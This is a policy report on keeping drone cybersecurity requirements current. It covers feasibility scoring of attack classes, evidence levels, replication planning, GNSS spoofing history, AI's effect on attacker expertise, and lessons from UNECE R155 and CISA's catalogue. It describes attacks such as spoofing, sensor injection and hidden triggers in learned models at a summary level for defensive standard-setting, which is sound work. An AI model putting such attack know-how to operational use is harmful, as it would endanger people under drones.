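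Other FAA-backed projects did include flights. *Securing UAS Fleets from Cyber Attacks*, from the research organisation CNA, describes a system that finds risky default settings on a drone, changes them and tells the operator. CNA demonstrated it with live flights of three commercial drones. FLYING's *FAA-Backed Project Trials Cybersecurity System for Uncrewed Traffic Management* reports trials by the Belgian company Unifly, which wants to create common security requirements for traffic services. These projects show that live testing is possible, but they aimed to demonstrate protections and did not measure how much effort an attack takes.

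A standing study should get legal permission for each experiment before scheduling it, and plan a fallback that can be run in a shielded chamber. Otherwise, the study may produce only another literature review.

### One cycle of the study

The team gathers new evidence every month, assigns each item an evidence level, and rescores the affected attack classes every quarter. Each year, it reproduces a few important results and then publishes a new edition. If someone releases a working attack tool, the team should rescore the tool's attack class at once.

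Sandia National Laboratories' *Emerging Technology Trends* (2023) is a modest precedent. It is a short, dated assessment of drone and counter-drone technology for people who protect sensitive sites, and it includes a forecast that better batteries would make the operators of rogue drones harder to locate. Dated forecasts are worth copying because readers can check them later. A study for a standards committee must also publish the points for every factor and the reason for each change, so that manufacturers can dispute them. For example, it might lower the points for expertise from 6 to 3 because a step-by-step guide appeared in May.

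#### Assigning an evidence level

The evidence level records how far somebody has shown an attack to work.

| Evidence level | What somebody has shown | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The attack works on a model of the drone | Signs that send a drone to a dangerous roof |
| Bench | It works on real components in a laboratory | Four synchronised transmitters that deceive two GNSS receivers |
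| Controlled flight | It affects a real drone in the air, with help from the experimenters | False gyroscope readings added by software |
| Unmodified commercial drone | It works on a drone as sold | Umbrellas that draw in a drone following a person |
| Real use | It has happened outside an experiment | Jamming at the Hong Kong drone show |

An attack often has several steps, and its level should be that of the step with the weakest evidence. For example, Han and Kim's flights relied on gyroscope errors added in software rather than caused by sound, so recording a hijacking by sound as "controlled flight" would overstate the evidence.

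Each record also needs the type of target, the software version and the date. A successful attack on an airliner or a ground robot does not show that the attack works on a drone, and an attack that worked on a 2021 drone may fail after an update.

A low evidence level shouldn't add points to the feasibility score. Jamming a new kind of radio link might be very easy even if nobody has published a test of it. It is better to use the evidence level to decide how much to trust the score, and therefore which results to reproduce.

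#### Choosing what to reproduce

Suppose the team can reproduce only two attacks in a year. Synchronised GNSS transmitters score 21 in the illustrative table, just above the limit of 19 for suburban delivery. If a second laboratory found the attack two points easier, delivery drones would need protection against it. Hidden triggers in learned models score 33, so even a large error would leave them above every limit. The team should therefore reproduce the transmitter attack first, although the triggers may be more interesting to research.

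The number of trials a replication needs depends on the original success rate. Xie and colleagues' umbrella brought the DJI Mini 4 Pro within 6 metres in three of ten flights. If the true rate is 30%, a second laboratory that flies five times has a 17% chance of seeing no success (0.7⁵), so five failures would be weak evidence that the attack doesn't work. The laboratory needs nine flights to bring that chance below 5%. For the HoverAir, which crashed in eight of ten flights, failures in the first two flights would be surprising.

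The laboratory should try the attack on both the original software version and the current one. If the attack fails only on the current version, the manufacturer has probably fixed the weakness. If it fails on both, the original result may depend on a condition the researchers didn't report. In either case, the team should keep the first result on file and note that a second laboratory could not repeat it.

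### Where the evidence comes from, and how it misleads

#### Research papers

Papers are the best source on how an attack works and what it needs, but a poor guide to how often it happens. Montaruli and colleagues found that 96.4% of the 28 reviews they examined covered GPS spoofing and jamming, while only 39.3% covered violations of software integrity. They warn that these figures measure academic interest, not how often the attacks occur. Researchers also have more reason to publish an attack that works than one that fails, so the literature makes drones look more vulnerable than they are.

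A committee that cited both A38 and the survey by Shrestha and colleagues as independent support for a likelihood rating would probably be counting one assessment twice. Sharad Shrestha and Mohammad Ababneh were both on the A38 team, and the survey covers 547 articles, close to A38's "nearly 550".

#### Vulnerability databases and advisories

Vulnerability databases list known software flaws, each with a number, a severity and often a fix. The A38 team matched its threats to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of flaw types, so a committee can search the databases for new entries by the codes on that list. Advisories such as CISA's on TCAS also include a judgement about whether an attack is likely outside a laboratory.

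The number of flaws listed in a vulnerability database depends heavily on who has been looking for them. Open-source autopilots attract more researchers than closed ones, and a manufacturer that pays people to report flaws will seem to have more. ASSURE's A58 catalogue describes PGFuzz, a program that searches autopilot software for inputs that make a drone break its safety rules. It found 156 bugs in three autopilots within 48 hours. All were previously unknown, so a database would not have listed them. Developers had confirmed 106 of them and patched nine.

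Many drone bugs may never reach a database. The same catalogue cites an analysis of 1,257 bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, of which 98.2% were logic bugs, where the program keeps running but the drone does the wrong thing. Developers may treat a parachute that opens at the wrong height as an ordinary fault even if an attacker could trigger it. The study should therefore also cover the developers' own bug trackers. It should cover default settings as well, because settings that worked as designed put the drones in CNA's project at risk.

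#### Interference reports

Aircraft that broadcast their position also broadcast a figure for its accuracy, so anyone with a network of receivers can map where satellite navigation is failing. ASSURE's *Mitigating GPS and ADS-B Risks for UAS* (2023) mapped where the figure fell below 7 during an event around Dallas-Fort Worth airport. A figure below 7 means that the broadcast position is no longer assured to within about 370 metres.

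Such maps show jamming better than spoofing, because a spoofed receiver may report excellent accuracy. Broadcasts also drop out when nobody is interfering. ASSURE's team examined how dropouts on flights in Alaska related to altitude, aircraft size and distance from the receiver. A study needs such a baseline before treating a gap as an attack.

Airliners and drones also fly at very different heights. A transmitter on flat ground can reach an aircraft at height h (in metres) out to roughly

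distance in kilometres ≈ 4.1 × √h

A powerful jammer on the ground can affect airliners at 10,700 metres from up to about 420 kilometres away, but drones at 120 metres from only about 45 kilometres. The area where it can affect airliners is therefore almost 90 times as large, so a jamming map made from airliner data can overstate the area where drones are at risk. Such a map can also miss a small jammer beside a parcel depot that may ground every drone there.

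#### Incident reports

Incident reports are the only source that connects an attack to actual harm, but operators can report only what they notice. The 96-hour reports proposed in Part 108 would leave out attacks that a drone defeated. An operator may also blame the wind for a landing caused by spoofing, or keep quiet about an attack to protect a contract.

The study can estimate how much it is missing if it has two separate sources. Suppose operators report 40 cases of interference in a city in a year, receivers on rooftops detect 60, and 12 cases appear in both lists. If the two sources miss cases independently, then

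estimated total = 40 × 60 / 12 = 200

Operators would have reported about one case in five. The true total is probably higher, because strong interference is more likely to appear in both lists and weak interference is more likely to be missing from both.

Confidential reporting would help, because drone operators might report attacks that they would rather not describe to the FAA. NASA already runs such a system for aviation, and drone operators could use it. The study should also ask operators for flight logs, since engineers can search old logs for newly discovered types of attack.

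#### Counter-drone products on sale

A counter-drone product can be strong evidence that an attack no longer needs an expert. If a customer can take over a drone's command link by pressing a button, the expertise score for using that product is 0, however much expertise went into developing it. The team should still see a demonstration, because sellers tend to test on drones that their product handles well and may not say which models resist it.

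Criminals can't necessarily get a product just because it exists. Inside Unmanned Systems' *How Federal Cyber Guidance Is Shaping the UAS/C-UAS Market* explains that US companies can sell jamming and takeover equipment to a small group of federal buyers, while airports, stadiums and local police are in practice limited to detection. The team should record the lawful price separately from the price of illegal imports or copies, because the second is what matters for a thief.

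#### War zones

In a war, drones face attacks that no civil laboratory could run. *Securing UAV Communications*, a white paper from the security company CENSUS, says that sophisticated electronic warfare in Ukraine has targeted both military and consumer drones. The consumer models are more relevant to a civil standard because they may share radios and receivers with delivery drones.

Evidence from a war is hard to use for scoring, though. Armies have powerful transmitters, trained crews and no need to hide from a radio regulator, so an attack that is routine at the front may still be difficult for a criminal in a suburb. Both sides also conceal some losses and exaggerate some successes. CENSUS sells security services, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. War evidence is most useful as an early warning. When a technique becomes common at the front, the team should find out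 how much it would cost a civilian to copy, without assuming that the cost is low.

### How GNSS spoofing spread

The history of GNSS spoofing shows why the classes need separate records. In December 2011, Iran displayed a captured American military drone, and an Iranian engineer later said spoofing had brought it down. American officials blamed a malfunction. CENSUS lists the case as spoofing, but a committee can't assign the case an evidence level without data from the drone.

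Six months later, the University of Texas team captured the Hornet Mini at White Sands. The team were specialists working with permission, and they gradually captured only one helicopter while it hovered.

The next large body of evidence came from ships' position broadcasts. C4ADS, a Washington research group, searched them and reported in *Above Us Only Stars* (2019) 9,883 suspected cases of spoofing affecting 1,311 vessels since February 2016. Many were near Russia, Crimea and Syria. The ships may not have been the intended targets, because some suddenly appeared to be at airports, which is consistent with an attempt to stop drones whose software prevents them from flying near airports.

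In September 2023, airline crews began to report spoofing in large numbers near conflict zones in the Middle East. In 2024, OPSGROUP, an organisation of flight crews and operators, formed a working group, which found that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January and about 1,500 a day by August. The group counted some 41,000 affected flights between 15 July and 15 August.

| Date | What happened | Count | Attack class it supports |
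|---|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | Iran acquires an American military drone | One, cause disputed | None |
| June 2012 | Texas team captures a drone at White Sands | One drone | Gradual capture, on a drone as sold |
| 2016 to 2018 | Ships report false positions | 9,883 suspected cases, 1,311 ships | Mainly crude false positions, in real use on ships |
| 2022 | Researchers spoof DJI and Autel drones in a chamber | A few models | Gradual capture, on unmodified commercial drones |
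| January 2024 | Airliners receive false positions | About 300 flights a day | Mainly crude false positions, in real use on airliners |
| August 2024 | Airliners receive false positions | About 1,500 flights a day | The same |

One transmitter under a busy airway can affect hundreds of flights a day, so the fivefold increase in affected flights in 2024 could have come from a few new sites or from existing ones operating for longer, without a fivefold increase in the number of people able to spoof a receiver. The committee should count affected flights to judge exposure and transmitter sites to judge how many attackers there are.

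Most of this interference was also cruder than what happened at White Sands. The transmitters affected everyone in range and did not follow any one aircraft. The airliner figures are therefore very good evidence that receivers must cope with jamming and crude false positions, but weak evidence that criminals can gradually capture a particular delivery drone. A committee would need a documented case, preferably with the drone's log, to record that class of attack as "real use" against civil drones.

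The score for gradual capture has fallen for a different reason: attackers can now follow published methods. A committee that tracked only the number of incidents would have missed this change.

### How AI changes expertise and time

An AI model can read a research paper, write the missing code, find the errors and explain each step to a person who has never used a radio. This mostly affects expertise and time, two of the five factors in the score. It may also lower the points for knowledge if the model can work out a drone's design from its software.

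The table shows how four illustrative scores would change if AI cut the time to a week (1 point) and let a proficient person do an expert's work (3 points).

| Attack class | Score now | Score with AI | New decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs computed to mislead a learned flight policy | 10+6+3+4+4 = 27 | 1+3+3+4+4 = 15 | Required for delivery and police |
| Several synchronised GNSS transmitters | 4+6+0+4+7 = 21 | 1+3+0+4+7 = 15 | Required for delivery |
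| Electromagnetic injection into sensor wiring | 4+6+0+10+7 = 27 | 1+3+0+10+7 = 21 | Required for police |
| Hidden triggers in a learned model | 10+6+7+10+0 = 33 | 1+3+7+10+0 = 21 | Required for police |

An attacker using AI still has to get within a few metres of a flying drone and obtain a bespoke transmitter, so attacks on hardware keep most of their points for window of opportunity and equipment. AI may also shorten these attacks less than the table assumes, because someone still has to order parts and run trials. AI could lower the rating of the attack on a learned policy the most, because an attacker can do nearly all the preparation on a computer.

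The team should measure the effect rather than change the scores on this reasoning alone. It could ask 20 engineers without security experience to try to reproduce a published attack in a shielded chamber within a week, half of them with an AI model and half without. The expertise score should fall if eight succeed with the model and one without, but stay the same if both groups fail at the same soldering step.

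Companies that run closed AI models can refuse requests and suspend accounts, but they have no such control over a model that someone has downloaded. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that the best downloadable models are six to seven months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model helps novices complete an attack in January, the team should plan to repeat the trial with downloadable models by July. The estimate is for cybersecurity, so the delay for radio or sensor attacks could be longer or shorter.

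#### Checking old signing keys

In September 2026, AI agents helped break the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number, which bears directly on drone updates. Many digital signatures rely on RSA, which is secure only as long as nobody can factor a very large number. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reports that Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with its Devin agent, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines.

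Adapting a published method to new equipment is the kind of work that separates a follower from the first attacker. But few novices have that much idle computing power, so the records are better evidence about time than about what someone could do at home.

Some older products still check signatures with 1024-bit keys. For the best known general method, the work needed to factor a number N grows roughly as

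exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. Weis said 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with fleets of graphics processors in data centres. Every drone a manufacturer has sold contains the public half of its signing key, so an attacker who factored that key could sign a malicious update without breaking into the manufacturer.

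The check takes little effort. The team should ask each manufacturer which algorithm and key length protect its updates and start-up code, whether older models still accept a retired key, and whether it can replace the key in drones already in use. The manufacturer may be unable to replace a key that is fixed in a chip.

### Indicators to track

Scores move in steps, so a team that looks only at totals may notice a trend late. Five measurements can give earlier warning.

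| Indicator | What to record | A starting value | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | The price of everything needed to repeat the attack | About $10,000 for the false aircraft shown to TCAS | Leaves out equipment that a laboratory already owned |
| Range | The greatest distance at which the attack worked, with the conditions | 7 metres by day and 15 at night for false obstacles | A stronger transmitter increases range without any new technique |
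| Success rate | Successes and attempts, per drone model and software version | 8 crashes in 10 flights for the HoverAir | The researchers may have left out failed attempts |
| Skill needed | The share of proficient people who can repeat it in a week | Not yet measured | Volunteers may be more able than typical attackers |
| Public tools | Whether working code or a finished device is available, and since when | Free software for generating GNSS signals | Published code may not run, or may lack a vital part |

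In open air, a transmitter needs four times the power to deliver the same signal at twice the distance. If someone reports spoofing a drone at 1,200 metres instead of 600, the team should compare the transmitter power used in each attack before concluding that the method has improved.

The team should write down in advance what would change a score. For synchronised GNSS transmitters, it might decide that a kit on sale for under $5,000 would reduce the equipment score from 7 to 4. That would bring the total to 18, within the limit for suburban delivery. If the team set the price threshold only after the kit appeared, manufacturers and residents would each have a reason to argue for a different one.

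### Secrecy and what to publish

Some of the best evidence is secret. Military and intelligence agencies know which attacks work on which drones, and manufacturers know what their customers have reported. After the alerts near Washington in March 2025, a study using only public data would have attributed them to an attacker, though there may not have been one.

One solution is to let a few members with security clearances see secret evidence and adjust a score without giving the details. The published entry would show which factor's score had changed, by how many points, and that the change was based on non-public evidence. Manufacturers couldn't check such a change, so it should lapse after a year unless the members renew it. Without a time limit, an agency could keep an attack on or off the list indefinitely for reasons outsiders couldn't examine.

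The study's publications can also make attacks easier. If the team published a complete procedure, other attackers could follow it, and the score for repeating the attack would apply instead of the score for developing it. The team should tell the manufacturer first and allow time for a fix, which may take months if the weakness is in the hardware. It can then publish the attack class, the evidence level, the points, the affected software versions and the measured results, but leave out the settings and code. Other laboratories that want to repeat the work can request them under an agreement.

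Withholding a result altogether is harder to justify. Operators who don't know about a weakness can't choose another drone or change the route, and attackers may already have found the weakness. Even if the manufacturer can't fix it, the team should publish that the drone fails and under what conditions, so that operators can at least avoid flying it over a crowded street.

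## Revising the requirements as threats change

When the standing study finds that an attack has become easier, drones are no safer until someone amends a document that manufacturers must follow. How long that takes depends largely on which document contains the list of attacks.

### Where to put the list

The FAA could put the list in the rule, in its advisory material, in an industry standard it accepts, or in a NIST publication it cites. The times below are rough estimates.

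| Place | Time to change an entry | Legal force | Openness | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule text | Years | Binds everyone the rule covers | Free to read; anyone can comment | The FAA, subject to White House review |
| FAA advisory material | Months to a year | Not binding; describes one method the FAA will accept | Free to read; the FAA often invites comments | The FAA |
| Accepted industry standard | One to three years | Binds manufacturers that declare compliance with it | Copies often cost money; members vote | The standards body, though the FAA can refuse an edition |
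| NIST publication | About a year | None until the FAA cites it | Free to read; anyone can comment | NIST, though the FAA chooses the edition |

Rule text has the most force but changes far too slowly for details such as drift rates. The FAA was due to propose Part 108 by September 2024 but did so in August 2025, as Ryan reports. An executive order required a final rule by 2 April 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). The FAA missed that deadline too, and the final rule was still under review in early December 2026. If the proposal had included a drift limit of half a metre per second, that limit would now be 16 months old and still not be in force. The airliner rule, which experts recommended in 2016, has been even slower.

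Citing "the latest edition" of a standard would not solve this problem, because a federal rule that incorporates a document by reference covers only the edition the agency approved. This is inconvenient, but it stops a private committee from changing manufacturers' legal duties without public comment.

The best solution is probably to split the requirements between the rule, a list published by the FAA, and technical standards. The rule would contain the duty to withstand the listed attack classes, the procedure for changing the list, and the maximum transition period. The FAA would publish the list free of charge and accept only standards that cover it, and standards bodies would write the test methods. If section 108.875 stays as general in the final Part 108 as it was in the proposal, the FAA could do this without amending the section. Each acceptance of a standard could expire after two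 years, so that an outdated edition doesn't stay valid through neglect.

A manufacturer might argue in court that the FAA had made a new rule without the required notice. A 30-day comment period for each change would weaken that argument but might not defeat it. Congress has told the FAA to convene a committee on cybersecurity standards for civil aircraft, according to GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026). That committee could examine the legal question before anyone relies on the answer.

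### How car regulators maintain their list

Car regulators already have a binding list of threats, in Annex 5 of *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) from UNECE, the UN commission that oversees international vehicle rules. An authority must refuse to approve a car model if the manufacturer has not considered every threat in the annex. The manufacturer must also consider any other relevant threat, so it can't ignore an attack just because the list is out of date.

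These duties continue after the car goes on sale. The manufacturer must continually monitor for attacks, including attacks on cars already on the road, and report at least once a year on what it found and whether its protections still work. If they don't, the authority can order the manufacturer to fix them. The certificate for the manufacturer's security management lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it if the manufacturer's reporting or response is inadequate.

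The yearly report is the part most worth copying for drones. Cars must record data that let engineers analyse attempted attacks as well as successful ones. A similar duty for drone manufacturers would give the standing study data on attacks that drones had withstood, which the incident reports proposed in Part 108 would leave out.

The entries are a poor model because they are incomplete. One, "Spoofing of messages by impersonation", gives GNSS messages as an example but does not specify the attacker's resources or what result counts as a pass. Authorities therefore have to share their assessment criteria through a database, comment on one another's criteria within 14 days and take unresolved differences to a working party. Complete entries would settle most questions about the criteria in advance.

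Annex 5 also lists protections, which manufacturers must use where they are relevant and sufficient. This caused trouble over spoofing, and regulators asked how the regulation applied to authenticating GNSS messages, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. In January 2023, the engineering society SAE International warned that one reading of the annex could restrict design (*UN R155*, 2023). A list of required results, such as staying within 30 metres of the route, is less likely to have this problem.

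The correction was uncontroversial but still took nine months. The written proposal is dated 4 April 2023, and all 35 parties present voted for it that June, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2023). A six-month period for objections followed. Nobody objected, and the change became binding on 5 January 2024, according to the United Nations (2024). An international agreement needs an objection period more than a national regulator does, but a drone committee without a faster procedure should still expect a formal amendment to take most of a year.

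### How CISA sets deadlines for fixes

UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to deal with new threats "within a reasonable timeframe", which leaves a lot of room for delay. Since November 2021, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has published a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and federal civilian agencies must fix each one by a specific deadline.

To enter the catalogue, a flaw needs an identification number, reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it or tried to, and a clear action users can take. Security research and published demonstration code do not count as exploitation, according to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. SecurityWeek reports that CISA says it updates the catalogue within 24 hours of receiving evidence of exploitation.

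The early results were good. Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley report in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* that organisations fixed listed flaws nine days faster on average than unlisted ones, and 36 days faster on systems connected to the internet. The share of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% at state, local and infrastructure organisations that used CISA's scanning service but had no binding deadlines. This suggests that deadlines help, although the two groups probably also differed in staff and money. CISA did not penalise agencies that missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, so much of the improvement at federal agencies may have come from the duty to report progress.

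In June 2026, CISA issued a directive that bases the deadline for fixing a flaw on four questions. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lists them: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether the attacker gains partial or total control. The deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, and some low-risk flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. The law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch.

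The directive binds only federal civilian agencies, but six days after CISA issued it, FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services, announced that matching rules would become mandatory by 7 December. The FAA could use the same approach by agreeing in advance how it will respond when the study changes an entry.

CISA's conditions for listing a flaw are too strict for drones. GNSS spoofing exploits an open signal, so it would rarely get a number as a flaw in a particular product. The umbrella attack that crashed the HoverAir would count only as research. CISA has good reason to wait for real attacks, because more than 25,000 new flaws appeared in 2022 and attackers never exploit most flaws. A drone committee has only about 20 attack classes to follow, and if it waited for real attacks, somebody might be hurt before it acted.

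### What should start a review

The committee should publish its triggers in advance, with a deadline for deciding whether to change the list. The ones below are illustrative.

| Trigger | Example | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody uses an attack against a civil drone | A flight log documents gradual GNSS capture of a delivery drone | 14 days |
| A drone that passed fails against a new attack within the budget | A red team finds a pattern of drift that defeats three approved models | 30 days |
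| An attack first works on an unmodified commercial drone | A printed sign sends a drone to the wrong roof | 60 days |
| A feasibility score crosses the limit for an operation | The total falls from 21 to 18 where the limit is 19 | 60 days |
| Drones start to use a new function | Delivery drones begin choosing landing places with a vision-language model | Next yearly edition |

A trigger starts a review but doesn't decide its result. For example, an attack that works on a commercial drone may still need equipment that few criminals could get. The committee would then update the evidence level and leave the requirement unchanged.

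The committee also needs a rule for removing classes from the list. If it removed a class as soon as its score rose above the limit, a class near the limit could be removed and restored every year, and manufacturers would take out a sensor only to put it back. The committee could instead remove a class only after its score has been at least 3 points above the limit in two successive yearly editions. Three points is a reasonable allowance for disagreement between raters.

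### From a report to a new requirement

For example, police drones must withstand an attack that uses several synchronised GNSS transmitters, but delivery drones do not have to. Under the threshold the study set in advance, a kit on sale for less than $5,000 would bring the attack's score within the limit for delivery drones. The dates below are invented.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | A dealer begins selling a kit for $4,500 |
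| 8 March | The study team finds the kit and lowers the total to 18, which starts a review |
| 19 April | In a shielded chamber, the kit deceives two of three delivery drone models |
| 20 April | The team gives the manufacturers the details |
| 23 April | The FAA restricts flights by the two models |
| 3 May | The committee decides to change the entry and publishes a draft for 30 days of comment |
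| 30 June | The FAA adopts the new entry |
| 1 January 2028 | New delivery drone designs must pass |
| 1 July 2028 | Delivery drones already in service must pass or stop flying over houses |

The equipment field for delivery drones changes from one transmitter to four synchronised ones. The 30-metre limit and the required outcome stay the same. A drone that detects spoofing by noticing that all the false signals come from one direction may now fail, and its manufacturer might add a camera that recognises landmarks. The laboratory can reuse its existing test for police drones.

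The new entry comes four months after the first sale, less than half the time the car regulators needed for their clarification. Drones already in service then have another year to comply. That is a long time to let drones with a known weakness fly over people's homes, so the restriction in April matters more than the date of the new entry.

### What to do about drones already flying

An operating limit is usually the quickest response. In the example, the FAA could require a person to compare each drone's live video with the map at least once a minute. A false signal that moves the drone at half a metre per second could take it 30 metres off course between checks. One person couldn't check 20 drones that often, so the operator would have to fly fewer of them or hire more people. Other weaknesses allow simpler limits, such as a ban on driveway landings after dusk if a projected pattern can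 mislead the drone.

Where a software fix exists, it is better than an operating limit, but a three-day deadline for the fix would be dangerous because testing a change to navigation software takes about two weeks. The red team needs perhaps three days, the cable trials of five attacks take four days with four rigs, and the operator should fly a few updated drones for a week before updating the rest. The committee could therefore require an operating limit within three days and a tested fix within 30. If the fix needs a new antenna or camera, the limit would stay in force until the operator had fitted one.

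Drones must be grounded if no limit on their use makes the danger acceptable. Suppose an attacker has stolen a manufacturer's signing key and can send a malicious update to every drone the manufacturer has sold. Operators can keep flying if they can switch off updates and confirm that each drone still has genuine software. Otherwise, the fleet should stay on the ground until the manufacturer replaces the key. Sheh and colleagues doubted that grounding a whole fleet was workable, and for a police department it could mean having no drone to search for a missing child. That is a strong reason to require replaceable keys before an emergency, but it does little to justify flying drones that an attacker can control.

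Older designs need more time to comply, but not a permanent exemption. UNECE allowed manufacturers of car models approved before July 2024 to use another suitable protection if a listed one was technically infeasible. A similar concession would be fair for drones as long as the substitute passes the same test. Without that condition, attackers could target the older drones instead.

Some manufacturers will close while their drones are still in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Germany raised this problem for cars in May 2026, asking what happens to safety duties if a manufacturer ceases operations. A drone manufacturer could deposit its source code and a means of signing updates with a trusted third party. Otherwise, its drones should lose permission to fly over people once they have a serious weakness that nobody can fix. CISA similarly tells agencies to remove listed software products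 that they cannot update.

### Who should run the study

Another organisation could run the study, but only the FAA can turn the findings into requirements, because in 2024 Congress gave it exclusive authority to regulate the cybersecurity of civil aircraft.

| Host | Expertise | Independence | Access to secret evidence | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSURE, the FAA's university centre | Drones and flight tests | Moderate; the FAA chooses its projects | Limited | One project at a time |
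| NIST | Measurement and attacks on AI | High; it doesn't regulate drones | Moderate | Yearly federal budget |
| CISA | Software flaws and urgent warnings | High; it doesn't approve drones | Good | Yearly federal budget |
| Industry information-sharing body | Incidents and product details | Low; members would judge their own products | Limited, but members may share company secrets | Members' fees |

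GAO's findings suggest that leaving the study to the FAA alone would be risky. The budget request for the FAA's cybersecurity research programme fell 28%, from $6.4 million in fiscal year 2024 to $4.6 million in 2026. Over the same period, the request for a programme that mainly protects the agency's own networks rose from nothing to $35 million. A team of eight might cost $2 million a year and its laboratory work another $1 million, together about two thirds of the 2026 research request.

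The FAA has also struggled to keep recurring work up to date. GAO examined eight of its systems and found a current security assessment for only one. The FAA had no comprehensive process for tracking its cybersecurity strategy, and only one of the seven offices responsible could produce the required business plan. In a new strategy in March 2026, the FAA promised better tracking. GAO examined air traffic systems and the agency's own networks, so its findings are only indirect evidence about a drone study. Such a study would also need to be updated every year, though.

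GAO judged that the FAA had fully met its goals for sharing threat intelligence and using cybersecurity research. The FAA also has a test range for classified work and leads a task force on aviation cybersecurity with the TSA and the Defense Department. The task force is a promising route for secret evidence because it followed all eight of GAO's recommended practices for collaboration. The FAA had not yet done classified work with industry partners, but officials said it could if the partners had clearances.

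ASSURE is probably the best host, provided it gets a five-year contract. Funding it project by project would leave gaps between editions. ASSURE's access to laboratories also needs to be settled first, because legal rulings altered A58's tests. NIST could review the scoring method, and CISA could send urgent warnings. The FAA should have to respond publicly to each recommendation within 60 days, but should be free to reject it.

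An industry body would be a useful source of incident reports but a poor host. Manufacturers might tell competitors about a failure in confidence, but few would vote to publish a finding that their own best-selling drone fails.

### Objections to a public list that keeps changing

A public list shows attackers where to look. CISA's catalogue faces the same objection, and its results suggest that publication helps defenders act faster. However, attackers already know about the flaws in that catalogue, whereas a drone entry may describe an attack that nobody has used. The committee should wait to publish a drone entry until operators have a limit they can apply. Keeping the entry secret would do more harm than good, because a small manufacturer can't protect its drones against an attack it hasn't heard of.

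Frequent changes would also cost small manufacturers the most per drone. Suppose a retest costs $40,000 and the list changes five times a year. Retesting then costs $200,000 a year, or $2,000 per drone for a company that sells 100 a year and $20 for one that sells 10,000. Collecting all but the urgent changes into one yearly edition, with a single retest, would reduce these costs to $400 and $4. Manufacturers that use the same autopilot and receiver could share the cable trials, but each would still need to test its own antennas and wiring.

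The committee can also exempt parts that have little effect on security. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group has proposed that car regulators stop assessing added equipment with negligible cyber risk if it connects only through an approved interface. Similarly, adding a cargo lamp that sends no data to the autopilot shouldn't require another spoofing test. Exempting small companies altogether would be a mistake, because a small manufacturer's drone is just as dangerous to the people under it.

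The complaint that industry-written standards favour established companies is harder to answer. Large companies can afford to send engineers to every meeting, and those engineers may sincerely prefer the method their own products use. They also know things regulators don't. SAE's warning about Annex 5 could have been technically correct and also protected its members' designs.

The FAA can reduce the advantage by keeping control of the attacker budgets and the results required to pass, and leaving only the test methods to the standards body. It should also accept other methods that demonstrate the same result. A new company whose drone uses a cheap camera to stay within 30 metres of its route could then pass, even if every large manufacturer on the committee had invested in antennas.
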